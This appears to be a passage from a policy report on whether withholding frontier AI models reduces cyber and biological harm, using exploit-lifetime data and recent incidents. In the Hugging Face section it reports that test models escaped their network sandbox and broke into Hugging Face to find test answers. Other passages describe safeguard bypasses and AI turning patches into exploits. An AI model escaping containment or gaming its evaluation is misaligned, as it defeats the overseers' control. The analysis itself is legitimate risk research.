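Some plans depend on a flaw that the software's maker doesn't know about. RAND's *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017) covers 207 exploits for such flaws, most of them developed by a private research group between 2002 and 2016. The estimated average time before somebody else found and disclosed a flaw, based on 127 of the exploits, was 6.9 years. A quarter of the flaws lasted no more than 18 months, and half lasted over five years.

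The risk of discovery was roughly constant over time, as the survival formula assumes. An average life of 6.9 years puts *s* at about 0.988, so about 5% of the flaws would become public during a four-month lag and 13.5% during a 12-month lag. Ablon and Bogart calculated that outsiders disclose about 5.7% of a stockpile in a typical year. That figure is lower partly because it is the median of the yearly rates and the stockpile includes flaws whose fate was unknown.

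These lifetimes may be overestimates. The study left out flaws that disappeared when programmers rewrote the code for other reasons, and several researchers told Ablon and Bogart that this was the most common way for an exploit to stop working. In Motherboard's *Zero Day Exploits Rarely Discovered By More Than One Group, Study Finds*, Logan Brown, whose company sold exploits, put the average life closer to one year. If the risk of losing a flaw is constant, that average would mean losing about 28% of them in four months.

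But an attacker who loses one flaw may still be able to carry out the plan. With three interchangeable flaws, each with an independent 50% chance of surviving the lag, the attacker would have an 87.5% chance of keeping at least one. An attacker waiting for a withheld model may not have found a flaw yet and may be relying on the model to find one. Repairs would stop that plan only if they left the target with no flaws that the model could find and exploit.

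### Has AI shortened those lifetimes?

AI has probably shortened the time that flaws stay secret when widely available models can find them. In April 2026, the Linux kernel maintainer greg k-h (2026) wrote on a security mailing list that different groups were reporting the same flaw within the few days it took to get a fix accepted. According to Slashdot's *Linus Torvalds*, the kernel's documentation now warns that several researchers find the same flaws with AI, "often on the same day". Bagnall (2026), in *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, estimated that perhaps a third of valid security bugs in Samba, a file-sharing program, were reported more than once.

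In the RAND data, by contrast, outsiders typically disclosed less than 1% of a stockpile in 90 days. But skilled researchers had chosen to keep the RAND flaws secret, while people chose to report the recent duplicates, and attackers may hold flaws that are harder to find than the reported ones.

Tests of rediscovery also give mixed results. *HoF-Bench* (2026) collected 95 publicly disclosed flaws that AI had found in eight software projects, then tested whether models below the frontier could find them again. The models found most of the flaws, but only over repeated scans with different models. Given extra context, every model found 21 of the flaws, and no model found 11 of them. *Benchmarking Mythos-Linked Bug Rediscovery* (2026) tested models on six flaws linked to Mythos, giving each model three attempts per flaw. GPT-5.5 found three, Claude Opus 4.7 found one, and the open-weight Kimi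 K2 found none.

A better procedure can make up for a weaker model. Provos (2026), in *The day after the zero-days*, describes using two public Claude models and the open-weight GLM 5.1 to find the 27-year-old OpenBSD flaw again, in code he had written himself in 1998. His program takes the models through fixed stages of investigation and doesn't let them stop early because the code looks fine. He concludes that defenders should assume attackers already have equivalent abilities. However, he knew the flaw existed, an advantage that an attacker searching unfamiliar code wouldn't have.

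People who sell exploits are adjusting too. In *Introducing the Half-Day*, written for the security firm Margin Research, d'Antoine (2026) says buyers must assume a shorter life for any secret flaw in software that frontier models examine heavily. This is a judgment about the market, and the article includes no new measurements of lifetimes.

Even if defenders find many more flaws, attackers' stockpiles of flaws may remain mostly intact. Mosk found that attackers were not using the extra flaws Glasswing firms disclosed, and that the number of previously unknown flaws exploited in those firms' products did not change. Defenders may have removed flaws that attackers would have found later, but the data don't yet show that this has disrupted attackers' existing plans.

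### Attackers who choose their moment

Some attackers would wait even if nobody withheld anything. Axelrod and Iliev (2014), in *Timing of cyber conflict*, model a government that has a way into a rival's computers and must decide when to use it. They call the chance that it will still work next year if unused its persistence, *P*, and the chance that it will still work if used its stealth, *S*. The government strikes only when the stakes reach a chosen threshold. If this happens with probability *q* in any year and then brings an average gain of *G*, the resource is worth

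*V* = *qG* / (1 − *wP* + *qw*(*P* − *S*)),

where *w* is how much a gain next year counts compared with one today.

In their example, a die roll sets the stakes each year, *w* is 0.9, and using the resource halves its chance of surviving. If persistence is only 10%, the government should strike on any roll. If persistence is 100%, it should wait for a four or higher. The government should wait longer when a few rare events matter far more than ordinary ones, as they often do in international conflict.

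A short lag barely hinders a government that can wait to attack. If it is saving the attack for a crisis that has a 1% chance of starting in any month, a four-month lag has only about a 4% chance of covering the start of the crisis. Withholding could matter enormously if the crisis did start during the lag, but usually the government would have spent those months waiting anyway.

Axelrod and Iliev also show that attackers should strike sooner when more people are looking for flaws, because a secret flaw is then less likely to remain usable. A head start for defenders could therefore lead some attackers to use their flaws before Glasswing finds them. There is no sign of such a rush in Mosk's unchanged count, but the count could also have stayed the same if defenders prevented about as many attacks as they hastened.

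The US government also keeps some flaws secret for use in its own operations. *After the Flood* (Daniel and Healey, 2026) argues that AI is finding so many flaws that the government must change how it decides which ones to keep.

Attackers lose little by waiting to decrypt data that stays sensitive for a long time. A spy agency can copy encrypted messages today and store them until it can read them. The owner can use stronger encryption for new messages but can't change the copies. A shipping schedule may be worthless in a month, but an informant's name can stay sensitive for decades.

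If a model could break the encryption, keeping the model from the agency for a year would protect the schedule but only postpone the informant's exposure. That year could still save the informant's life if somebody moved the informant to safety in time. It would also give people time to change the encryption on messages that nobody had copied yet.

### A group that persisted for years

Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that attacked the Tokyo subway with the nerve agent sarin in 1995, kept trying to build weapons for about five years. The Strategist's *Aum Shinrikyo's legacy of toxic terror* dates the cult's first weapons laboratory to 1990. Its early biological attacks failed so completely that nobody noticed them, and another in 1993 injured no one. It had more success with chemical weapons.

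*Aum Shinrikyo* (Danzig, Sageman and Leighton, 2011) examines how the group developed these weapons. It draws on extensive interviews with key members, including some on death row, according to NTI's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo*.

A four-month delay would probably not have discouraged a cult that carried on through three years of failure. But the longer the cult continued, the more chances others had to discover it. In January 1995, a newspaper reported that investigators had found traces of a nerve agent near one of its sites, and the cult destroyed much of its stock. Police raided its premises two days after the subway attack.

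If groups like Aum lasted five years on average before the police stopped them, *s* would be about 0.983. A four-month lag would then prevent about 6% of the harm and a 12-month lag about 18%. But one group isn't enough to establish a rate. Aum was also patient in pursuing weapons, not in holding them back. It attacked several times during those years, using the weapons it had even when they didn't work.

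### Attackers who do not wait

Many criminals have no reason to save a capability for later. Axelrod and Iliev find that attackers whose stakes stay the same, such as thieves who sell stolen card details, should strike as soon and as often as they can. Healey (2026), in *Driven by AI, the Future of Cybersecurity Will Resemble the Past*, similarly contrasts intelligence agencies, which may stay hidden in a network for years, with ransomware gangs, which lock victims' data and demand payment. The gangs hit many targets quickly and care little which ones.

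Withholding can prevent some of these attacks rather than just delay them, because the gangs won't carry out extra attacks later to make up for the lost months. However, they will spend those months attacking with whatever other tools they have, so withholding prevents only the additional harm the model would have enabled, which is its marginal risk.

For many attacks, releasing a frontier model may add no risk. *The Exploit Was the Bottleneck* (Ezra and Zhang, 2026) describes one operator who used a few hundred AI agents to break into 395 organisations in 48 countries, about half of them schools. The agents ran on a cheap open-weight model. Withholding a frontier model did not protect those schools, because the operator already had an adequate substitute.

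Other criminals don't need to exploit a software flaw. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* cites Verizon's finding that attackers exploited flaws in 20% of breaches, abused passwords or other credentials in 22%, and used phishing, which tricks people with fake messages, in 16%. In a different set of incidents, the security firm Mandiant found that exploiting flaws was the most common entry method it could identify, at 33%. Attackers who exploited flaws often used known ones that the victim hadn't fixed. A restriction on finding new flaws would leave much of this crime unaffected, though a model that also automated the rest of an attack could make it worse.

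Among impatient attackers, withholding therefore most affects those who want to do something their present tools can't. Some will give up or move on before a substitute arrives. Someone who wants revenge after losing a job may feel differently in four months, which would make *s* much lower for that person than for a professional gang.

### When postponement has value

An attack that comes later may meet better defences. Suppose improvements multiply the harm a successful plan would do by *d* each month. Withholding then reduces the expected harm by

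1 − (*sd*)ᴸ.

If *s* is 0.98 and *d* is 0.95, a four-month lag reduces the harm by 25% instead of 8%, and a 12-month lag by 58% instead of 22%. The improvements reduce the harm if the attack happens after them, even if withholding didn't cause them.

The most useful improvements work even when defenders haven't found the particular flaw an attacker knows about. Provos recommends requiring physical security keys for logging in, blocking servers from contacting outside addresses without approval, and letting only approved programs run. In his own analysis of publicly reported breaches, these three controls would have impeded about 65% of the incidents. If a fifth of the organisations without them installed all three during a lag, and attackers chose targets at random, the controls would impede about 13% of incidents like the ones he studied. An impeded attack may still succeed, so the reduction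 in harm could be smaller.

Provos argues that these controls are now much cheaper because one engineer with AI can do most of the work. But organisations that have put off such work for a decade may do so for a few more months.

Attackers can also improve during the lag. If better tools raise the harm a plan would do by 3% a month and defences don't improve, *d* is 1.03, and a four-month lag increases the expected harm by about 4%. Healey thinks defence may eventually prevail, but only after years in which AI finds flaws faster than people can repair them. He expects the early benefits to go to well-funded security teams and to customers of the large AI companies and platforms. Home routers, medical devices and industrial equipment usually lack that protection, so the same delay could help a bank and leave a factory worse off.

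Discounting can make postponement look better than it is. At Commey's discount rate of 0.35 a year, moving an attack back by four months makes its harm count about 11% less, even if it hurts the same number of people just as badly. That is more than the 8% of harm that the delay prevents when *s* is 0.98. A developer should count the extra months people have before an attack, and any use they can make of them, but it shouldn't treat the victims' injuries as smaller because they happen later.

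### Why biology is different

Biological defences often take years to build. A vaccine, for example, must go through trials, manufacturing and delivery. If a vaccine programme takes five years, a four-month lag covers less than 7% of that time, and a partly developed vaccine protects hardly anyone outside the trials. Software defenders, by contrast, can make some repairs within weeks, and each completed repair helps at once.

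Over a short lag, *d* would therefore stay close to 1 in biology, and withholding would prevent harm mainly by giving plans time to collapse. An organised group might find waiting risky if it already had a laboratory, had made suspicious purchases and had members who could inform on it, but a lone person who had bought nothing and told nobody could wait at almost no risk.

Some useful measures take less time than developing a vaccine. Companies that sell synthetic DNA could start screening more orders within months if they already had the software and staff, and a government could add to its stock of protective equipment. These measures could make an attack harder or less deadly, though they would not replace a vaccine.

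A small reduction in risk can matter a great deal if the possible harm is large enough. If a biological attack would do 10,000 units of harm and had a 10% chance of following an immediate release, the expected harm would be 1,000 units. Preventing 8% of that would save 80 units, which could justify a substantial burden on excluded users. But if those users include scientists developing vaccines, withholding may also delay the defence that would reduce the harm most. Giving these scientists vetted access would avoid much of that delay.

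A vaccine takes years to develop, and an AI developer can't gain that much time by withholding each new model for four months. If others always catch up in four months, attackers will get every dangerous capability four months after it first appears, however many models the developer withholds. The lag may be longer in biology than in cybersecurity, but nobody has measured it well enough to plan a vaccine programme around it.

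## Does a surge of harm in the first weeks make a short delay worth more?

A capability may do the most harm in the weeks after it becomes widely available, when many flaws still have no fix, security staff don't yet know what the new attacks look like, and the developer hasn't learned which requests get past its safeguards. Attackers are also curious about anything new. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reports that in the month GLM-5.2 came out, hackers on Russian-language forums were discussing how easy it was to get around the model's restrictions.

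But attackers have to learn to use a new model too. A gang may need months to build reliable tools around it, in which case the worst attacks would come later. Even if harm peaks in the first weeks, withholding the model might only move the peak to when a rival releases an equivalent.

### Moving a peak and lowering it

Suppose a capability does 40 units of harm in its first month on general release and 5 units in every month after that. If the developer withholds it, a rival will publish an equivalent after four months. The table shows the harm each month, using invented numbers.

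| Month | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Released now | 40 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 65 |
| Withheld, nobody prepares | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 40 | 5 | 45 |
| Withheld, preparation halves the peak | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 20 | 5 | 25 |

If nobody prepares, the peak does as much damage in month 5 as it would have in month 1. Withholding then prevents only 20 units of harm, which is four months of the ordinary harm that follows a peak. If excluded users lose 6 units a month, they lose 24 in total, so withholding does 4 units more harm than good. If defenders use the four months to halve the peak, withholding prevents 40 units of harm, 16 more than excluded users lose.

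In the earlier worked example, which used the same rates, a four-month restriction produced a net gain of 31. But that figure assumes the first month's 40 units of harm are prevented permanently, which is right only if the rival's release causes no surge of its own.

If withholding delays the peak in harm without lowering it, a shorter lag reduces the harm avoided and the cost to excluded users by the same proportion, however high the peak is. Cutting the lag from 12 months to four, for example, reduces both by two thirds, with the harm avoided falling from 60 units to 20 and the cost from 72 to 24. If preparation halves the peak with either lag, the harm avoided falls by only half, from 80 to 40, while the cost still falls by two thirds, so the shorter lag makes withholding more worthwhile.

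If preparation removes a share *r* of the peak during a lag of *L* months, the net value of withholding is

5*L* + 40*r* − 6*L* = 40*r* − *L*.

A four-month restriction must therefore remove more than 10% of the peak to be worthwhile. For a two-week restriction the threshold is only 1.25%, but defenders have just two weeks to reach it. A short delay is most valuable when defenders can get a lot done in the first few days, as a company may if it can fix its most exposed systems straight away.

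### What happens after a flaw becomes public

Records of software flaws offer a rough test of whether harm surges early, because publishing a flaw gives everyone knowledge that only a few people had before. Bilge and Dumitras (2013), in *Investigating Zero-Day Attacks*, used data from 11 million Windows computers to study 18 flaws that attackers had exploited before anyone published them. These attacks lasted 312 days on average, and 15 of the 18 flaws affected fewer than 1,000 of the computers. After publication, between 183 and 85,000 more malicious files exploiting the flaws appeared each day. The number of files doesn't show how many victims there were, but Bilge and Dumitras doubted that attackers repackaging the same program could explain the whole increase.

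They also looked at flaws that attackers took up only after publication, and found that attacks on 42% of them began within 30 days.

More recent records show a weaker concentration in the first weeks. VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026) covers 495 flaws that attackers were first known to exploit in the first half of 2026. Attackers had already used 116 of them by the day of publication. They started using another 75 in the following month, 156 in the rest of the first year and 148 later still. The 75 in the first month compares with an average of about 14 a month over the next eleven. But for four fifths of the flaws first exploited after publication, the first known attack came more than a month later.

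Other companies report much faster attacks. According to the security firm Rapid7, 71% of vulnerability exploitation in the third quarter started within a week of disclosure (Pogorelec, 2026, *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure*). VulnCheck's count includes 55 flaws that had been public for over four years, and such differences in coverage may explain much of the disagreement.

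In 2025, exploitation began an average of seven days before the patch was released, according to Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026). In 2018, it began an average of 63 days after the patch, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*. A few flaws exploited long before their patches can make the average negative, so it doesn't mean that most attacks come before the patch. But attackers who already know of a flaw don't need to wait for someone to publish it, and counting only the surge after publication misses the harm they have already done.

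It is also unclear how much AI has sped up exploitation. Garrity (2026), summarizing VulnCheck's report, writes that the median time from publication to exploitation fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 in the first half of 2026. Yet attackers exploited roughly 200 flaws within a month of publication, close to VulnCheck's figures for 2024 and 2025, even though the number of published flaws had risen 45% in six months.

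Google's figures look worse. Greig (2026), in *Google: Vulnerability disclosures double to 10,000 per month*, reports that 141 flaws were both published and exploited in the first eight months of 2026, against 127 in all of 2025. Google's researchers attribute the rise to attackers quickly exploiting known flaws. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) concludes that AI is measurably changing the pace of exploitation.

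None of these datasets compares attacks before and after the release of a particular model. Townsend (2026) reports in *High-Severity Flaws Exploited in Three Days as Ransomware Dominates Q3* that AI appeared in only 8% of the incidents Rapid7 tracked between July and September, when Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights. Investigators can easily miss an attacker's use of AI, so the true share may be higher. Still, the case for a surge after a model's release rests mainly on the analogy with published flaws and on experiments.

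### Turning fixes into attacks

A new model can help attackers immediately if it can work out a flaw from the published fix. The fix shows what was wrong with the old code, and anyone who hasn't installed it is still running that code. Exploiting this patch gap used to take scarce expertise and often several weeks. The WannaCry malware spread in 2017, 59 days after Microsoft published a fix for the flaw it used.

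Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring LLMs’ impact on N-day exploits*, tested whether Anthropic's models could do this work on their own with their safeguards switched off. Mythos Preview built eight working attacks from 18 fixes to the part of Firefox that runs code in web pages. The first took less than an hour, and all eight took about 12 hours. Users had waited a median of 19 days for the releases that contained those fixes. Opus 4.8, the best publicly available model in the test, built two attacks.

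Microsoft doesn't publish the source code of Windows, which makes its fixes harder to interpret. Mythos Preview still turned eight of 21 fixes into attacks that gave an ordinary user full control of the machine, at an average cost of about $2,000 each. None of the other models produced a working attack of this kind. Windows Autopatch, Microsoft's automatic update service, typically takes seven days to offer a patch to 90% of enrolled devices, and Mythos Preview would have finished all eight attacks before the first device got the update.

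These tests make attacks look somewhat easier than they are. The Firefox test used one component instead of the whole browser, so a real attacker would have to overcome more protections. An attacker also has to find victims, deliver the attack and avoid detection.

Epoch AI later tested an open-weight model, GLM-5.3, on the complete browser. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) found that the model could attack all six Firefox versions released between 17 September and 26 October, using fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet shipped. The attacker could read files on a user's computer if the user just loaded a web page. Each attack cost about $1,000 in computing, and the fastest took 12 hours. None of the companies providing access to the model blocked the work.

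The $1,000 figure leaves out most of the project's cost. Ament and colleagues spent over $100,000 on Firefox, including the cost of running preliminary tests and building a realistic environment. They spent about as much on Google Chrome but failed to break into it. An attacker starting from nothing might therefore pay far more for the first success than for the next five, and might need longer than the first few days after a model's release.

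Automated attacks of this kind have already happened outside the laboratory. *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (Markovic, 2026) reports that Google and Mandiant found an AI framework exploiting patched flaws with no human input.

### Can hurried fixes help attackers?

A head start can lower the peak of harm only if defenders publish fixes, but each fix also gives attackers a clue about the flaw it repairs. Mozilla made 423 fixes to Firefox in April, roughly as many as in the previous 14 months combined, according to CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes*. If fixes become public at a steady rate and ship 19 days later, April's pace would leave about 270 public but unshipped at any moment, compared with 19 at the earlier pace of 30 a month.

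The clues in a fix matter less if attackers could find the flaw anyway. Suppose an attacker with a new model has a 20% chance of finding a certain flaw unaided and an 80% chance with a fix to study. Releasing the fix raises the risk to 80% for users who haven't installed it and removes the risk for those who have, so the average risk drops below 20% once more than three quarters of users have installed it. If nine tenths have installed it after a week, the average risk falls to 8%.

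Fixes published early in a head start will mostly have reached browser and Windows users before attackers get the model, but those published in the last few days may not have. The objection is much more serious for medical devices and industrial equipment, which may install updates only during fixed maintenance periods. If a hospital's scanner shares some code with a browser and gets updates twice a year, a fix published in May could leave the scanner more exposed until November than if no fix had been published.

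Disguising a fix doesn't seem to help much. Mozilla described its fixes as ordinary improvements, but GLM-5.3 identified which ones concerned security (KIberblick, *Offenes Modell macht Patches zu Exploits*, 2026). Mozilla also keeps its reports on fixed flaws private until most users have the update (Braun and Kerschbaumer, *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2026 Q3*, 2026), but the changed code is public. Attackers may not even need the code. Schneier (*AIs Compress Exploit Timeline*, 2026) quotes a developer whose own AI agents found a flaw before the public patch, with only a rough idea of what it involved.

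Ament and colleagues recommend keeping fixes private until they are ready to ship, and shipping them faster. Firefox and Chrome now release updates weekly. At April's pace, a seven-day gap would leave about 100 fixes exposed instead of 270. But an attacker may need only one or two of them, and GLM-5.3 needed less than two days. Weekly releases may therefore reduce the number of people attacked without stopping attacks altogether.

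Deadlines for publishing software flaws involve a similar trade-off. According to Zorz (2026), in *Google Project Zero will disclose bugs after 90 days, fixed or not*, Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, will publish details of a flaw 90 days after reporting it, whether or not a fix exists. Zorz also reports that the team will cut this period to 30 days in 2028. The deadline puts pressure on slow companies, but if a company still misses it, attackers get the details before users have a fix.

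Continuing to fix flaws during a head start also helps because many attacks need several flaws at once. Mozilla says some of the flaws it fixed would be useful only in combination with others. All of GLM-5.3's attacks on the latest Firefox versions relied on the same additional, unpublished flaw. Ament and colleagues reported it, and Mozilla fixed it in the release of 27 October. That repair should make later attacks harder, whichever new fix they start from. Schneier (2026), in *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox*, thinks the technology favours defenders as long as they can get patches to users quickly.

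### Sexualised images made with Grok

In one surge outside cybersecurity, the people at risk could do almost nothing to prepare. Around the beginning of January 2026, users of the social network X used Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, to make large numbers of sexualised images of real women, and some of children. Many just replied to a photograph and asked Grok to undress the person in it. xAI first limited the feature to paying subscribers, and in mid-January it announced that it had blocked edits that put real people in revealing clothing.

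Other apps could already make such images, but Grok made it easy to do so on a network with a huge audience and posted the results there. If xAI had delayed the feature until March and then launched it unchanged, the same surge would probably have come then. Women whose photographs were already online had no way to protect themselves comparable to installing a software patch.

If xAI had built better safeguards before launch, they would have prevented much of the harm without any delay. xAI announced the block within a few weeks of the surge, so a delay of that length might have been enough to build it. The benefit would have come from using the time to build the block, and a longer delay would have added little once the block worked.

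xAI could also change Grok after the harm began, which the developer of an open-weight image model could not have done.

### Releasing a model in stages

A staged release can spread a surge over a longer period. Suppose releasing a model to everyone at once would cause 90 units of harm in the first month. The developer instead admits users in three equal groups, a month apart, each with a third of the attackers. If nobody repairs anything in between, there are three surges of 30 units. The total is the same, but staging the release can still help if emergency responders can cope with 30 units at a time but not with 90.

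If defenders close half of the remaining openings between one stage and the next, the surges do 30, 15 and 7.5 units of harm, or 52.5 in total. A developer that runs the model itself can also tighten its safeguards after each stage, once it has seen how people get around them.

A staged release works less well if most attackers are in the last group to get access. Z.ai previewed GLM-5.3 to security partners for two weeks, and then nearly all the potential attackers got the model at once. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai followed it with GLM-5.3 Flash, a smaller and cheaper model, and also published its weights. The programmer jyn, in *a year to fix security*, warned that cheap models capable of dangerous hacking were now available to anyone, and that the remaining hard part was getting fixes installed.

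The smaller model could cause a second surge by reaching people who couldn't run or afford the first. Its size depends on whether defenders have repaired the flaws that both models can find. Even if defenders did nothing before the first release, they have had some time since then to repair them.

A more capable successor, however, may find flaws that earlier models missed. If one arrives every four months, defenders could face a new surge each time, and fixing the flaws the last model found would prevent only part of the next surge. Faster updates and stricter login checks would help against every surge.

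## Which excluded users lose something that later access cannot restore?

For some excluded users, a rival's release of an equivalent model comes too late because bidding has closed, an intruder has already copied their customer records, or a competitor with early access has signed up the customers they wanted. Others, such as a programmer who wanted to tidy up some old code, lose little except time.

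The table shows how five invented losses change when the lag falls from 12 months to four.

| Excluded user | Loss with a 12-month lag | Loss with a 4-month lag | Fall in loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| A laboratory that loses 1 unit for each month its project is late | 12 | 4 | 67% |
| A firm that needs the model for a bid worth 10, due in two months | 10 | 10 | 0% |
| A firm that needs the model for a bid worth 10, due in six months | 10 | 0 | 100% |
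| A group of companies that suffers one break-in a month, each doing 1 unit of damage the model would have prevented | 12 | 4 | 67% |
| A start-up whose rival has the model and uses it to win a 10-unit contract in the first month | 10 | 10 | 0% |

A company that suffers a break-in in March, while it lacks the withheld model, doesn't recover what it lost when a substitute arrives in April. But if break-ins happen at a steady rate, a shorter wait for a substitute means that fewer companies suffer one in the meantime, so the group's total loss shrinks in proportion to the wait even though each victim's loss is permanent. Urgent needs refute the claim that costs and benefits shrink equally only if many of those needs already exist when the restriction begins, as they would for a hospital under attack that day.

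A deadline can also turn a short delay into a long one. The World Health Organization recommends strains for the northern winter's flu vaccine around February. A laboratory that gets a useful model in April instead of January has waited three months, but its results can't influence the choice of strains until the following year.

Documented medical cases of this kind are hard to find. Fable 5.2's safeguards seem to hinder most scientists very little, but even with a good average score, they could still block most of a virologist's requests. The best-documented urgent case comes from cybersecurity.

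### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, an AI agent broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says the agent used a malicious dataset to run its own code on a data-processing machine. It then took control of the machine, collected passwords and access keys, and spread through several internal systems over a weekend. Elastic, a software company, dates this spread to roughly 9 to 13 July and puts the number of reconstructed actions at about 17,600, which would be about 180 an hour over four full days.

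Hugging Face's own AI-based monitoring raised the alarm. Its staff had to work out what the agent had done, which passwords it had accessed and which of its actions were decoys. They tried to analyse a log of more than 17,000 events with frontier models hosted by other companies, but this meant sending the models real attack commands and malicious code, and the providers' safeguards blocked the requests. The staff switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model they ran on their own machines. Their AI agents did in hours what would usually take days, and none of the stolen passwords left the company's systems.

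Five days after Hugging Face disclosed the break-in, OpenAI (2026) announced that its models had carried it out. OpenAI had been testing how well GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model could exploit software flaws, and had reduced their refusals for the test. The models found a previously unknown flaw in the software meant to limit their network access, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face to look for the test's answers. Withholding the more capable model from the public had not protected Hugging Face from it.

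Hugging Face could not have waited for a later release. Cisco Talos, a security research group, notes that after every refusal an analyst has to go back to doing the work by hand, and that a team has no time to spare during a live incident. The damage was already serious. Rob T. Lee, who co-wrote a post-mortem of the attack, writes for the training organisation SANS that Hugging Face rebuilt about a third of its infrastructure, although the company reported that the attacker took no user data.

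Diffusion gave Hugging Face the model it needed. Z.ai had released GLM-5.2 in mid-June, according to Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model*, so the model was about a month old when Hugging Face used it. If the attack had come in May, Hugging Face would have had to use an older open-weight model or do more of the work by hand. An older model might have been good enough, because reading a record of an attack may take less skill than planning one. GLM-5.2 was an adequate substitute for the best closed models on this task, even though it was months behind them at hacking.

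It is unclear how much the refusals harmed Hugging Face. The company has not said how much time it lost before switching, and neither it nor OpenAI has named the providers that refused. The refusals came from safeguards on particular requests rather than an admission list, so Hugging Face could still use the hosted models for other work.

Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, told Forlini that open models let defenders work "without asking anyone's permission". Delangue runs a business built on open models and has long opposed restricting them. The company was more cautious in its own disclosure, where it said the incident was not an argument against safety measures on hosted models.

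David Sacks, formerly the Trump administration's AI adviser, argued that there was no reason to limit American models on tasks that Chinese models handle without trouble. This is a good argument when the task is analysing logs. An attacker can download GLM-5.2 as easily as a defender can, so refusing the request prevents very little. The argument doesn't apply to tasks that only the stronger American models can do.

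### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In June 2026, a US government order briefly took two models away from people who already had them. Anthropic had released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June and Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, to a small number of Glasswing partners. On 12 June, the government ordered Anthropic to suspend access for all foreign nationals, including those on its own staff. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality as they logged in, so it cut off everyone. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic objected to the recall of a model deployed to hundreds of millions of people and apologised to customers.

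Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said officials feared that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries might use the models, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the order followed a report by Amazon researchers, who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and used the model to identify several software flaws.

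Access came back in stages. On 26 June, the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to more than 100 US organisations that run and defend critical infrastructure, though it was unclear at the time which ones (Fatimah, *US allows partial release of Anthropic's Mythos AI model*, 2026). Their foreign employees could use it too. Everyone else still needed a licence (Axios, *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*, 2026). The government lifted its controls on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them (Axios, *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5*, 2026), and Fable 5 returned the next day. Glasswing partners outside the United States had to wait longer for Mythos 5.

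Customers quickly complained about the suspension. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic's AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026) describes a letter in which more than a hundred technology and security executives told the government that it had taken the best models away from defenders. Camille Stewart Gloster, a former US cybersecurity official, said the suspension left less time to prepare for attackers with similar tools. She also warned that broad restrictions could divide security teams that employ people from several countries. The article gives no example of a flaw that went unfixed or a break-in that succeeded because of the suspension.

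The losses may have been modest. Fable 5 had been out for only three days, so few companies can have come to depend on it, and older models such as Opus 4.8 remained available. But switching models takes time. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* warned that software connected to Fable 5 might stop working, and advised companies to check their contracts, data rules and testing requirements before moving to another model. A company that makes those checks loses the same amount of time whether the suspension lasts 18 days or six months.

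The case for the order was also weaker because other models could do the same work. When Anthropic repeated the tests in Amazon's report, several less capable models, including GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws. Every model it tried, even its small Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the one exploit in the report. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but if it is right, blocking that technique prevented almost no harm, because attackers could get the same help from other models.

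Defenders could get that help elsewhere too, but the order took away the whole model. Biologists and accountants lost Fable 5 because of a dispute over software flaws. They needed a substitute as good as Fable 5 at biology or accounting, and Haiku 4.5's ability to reproduce one exploit did not help them. A restriction aimed at one narrow ability can therefore do little good and much more harm if it covers everything the model does.

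Part of the loss continued after the suspension ended. Anthropic trained a new safeguard that blocked the reported technique over 99% of the time but also flagged more harmless requests during ordinary coding. Fable 5 passed these requests to Opus 4.8, so users who had regained access still got the older model for some routine work.

### Banks without Mythos

JPMorganChase was the only bank among the first organisations to get Mythos Preview. Morgan Stanley, Goldman Sachs and Bank of New York Mellon followed, but eurozone banks still had no access on 8 May, according to S&P Global. In mid-July, large British banks still had no access and no date for getting it. Seers reports in *UK banks' lack of Mythos access a wake-up call* that the few banks in Britain with access were mainly the local operations of American lenders. Tearsheet's *What Fifth Third's invitation to Project Glasswing says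 about the bank's role* notes that one US regional bank also got access, so size was not the only criterion.

An opinion article in American Banker argues that community banks, credit unions and payment companies become targets when only about 50 organisations have the model. This is plausible if criminals rob whichever bank is easiest. Each bank that fixes its systems then pushes some criminals towards banks that haven't. An excluded bank may therefore end up worse off than if nobody had the model, and later access would not return the money stolen from it.

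Shared software has the opposite effect. If JPMorganChase finds a flaw in an operating system that other banks also use, and the maker fixes it, the excluded banks are safer too. Which effect is larger depends on whether the flaws are in common products or in code each bank wrote for itself. None of these reports identifies a bank that lost money because it lacked Mythos.

Not every excluded bank objected. Deutsche Bank's chief executive, Christian Sewing, said that everyone was trying to get access but that it was right to limit it for now, according to techpartner.news' *Banking industry scrambles for Anthropic's Mythos as global regulators review risks*.

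Large banks also found other help. The Dutch bank ING set up protections by working with suppliers that had access to Mythos. FStech's *UK banks gain access to OpenAI cybersecurity tool* reports that OpenAI gave nine major British banks access to GPT-5.5 Cyber while Mythos was still closed to them. A credit union with a small technology budget is much less likely to get such an offer, so it may have to wait until a suitable model is on general sale.

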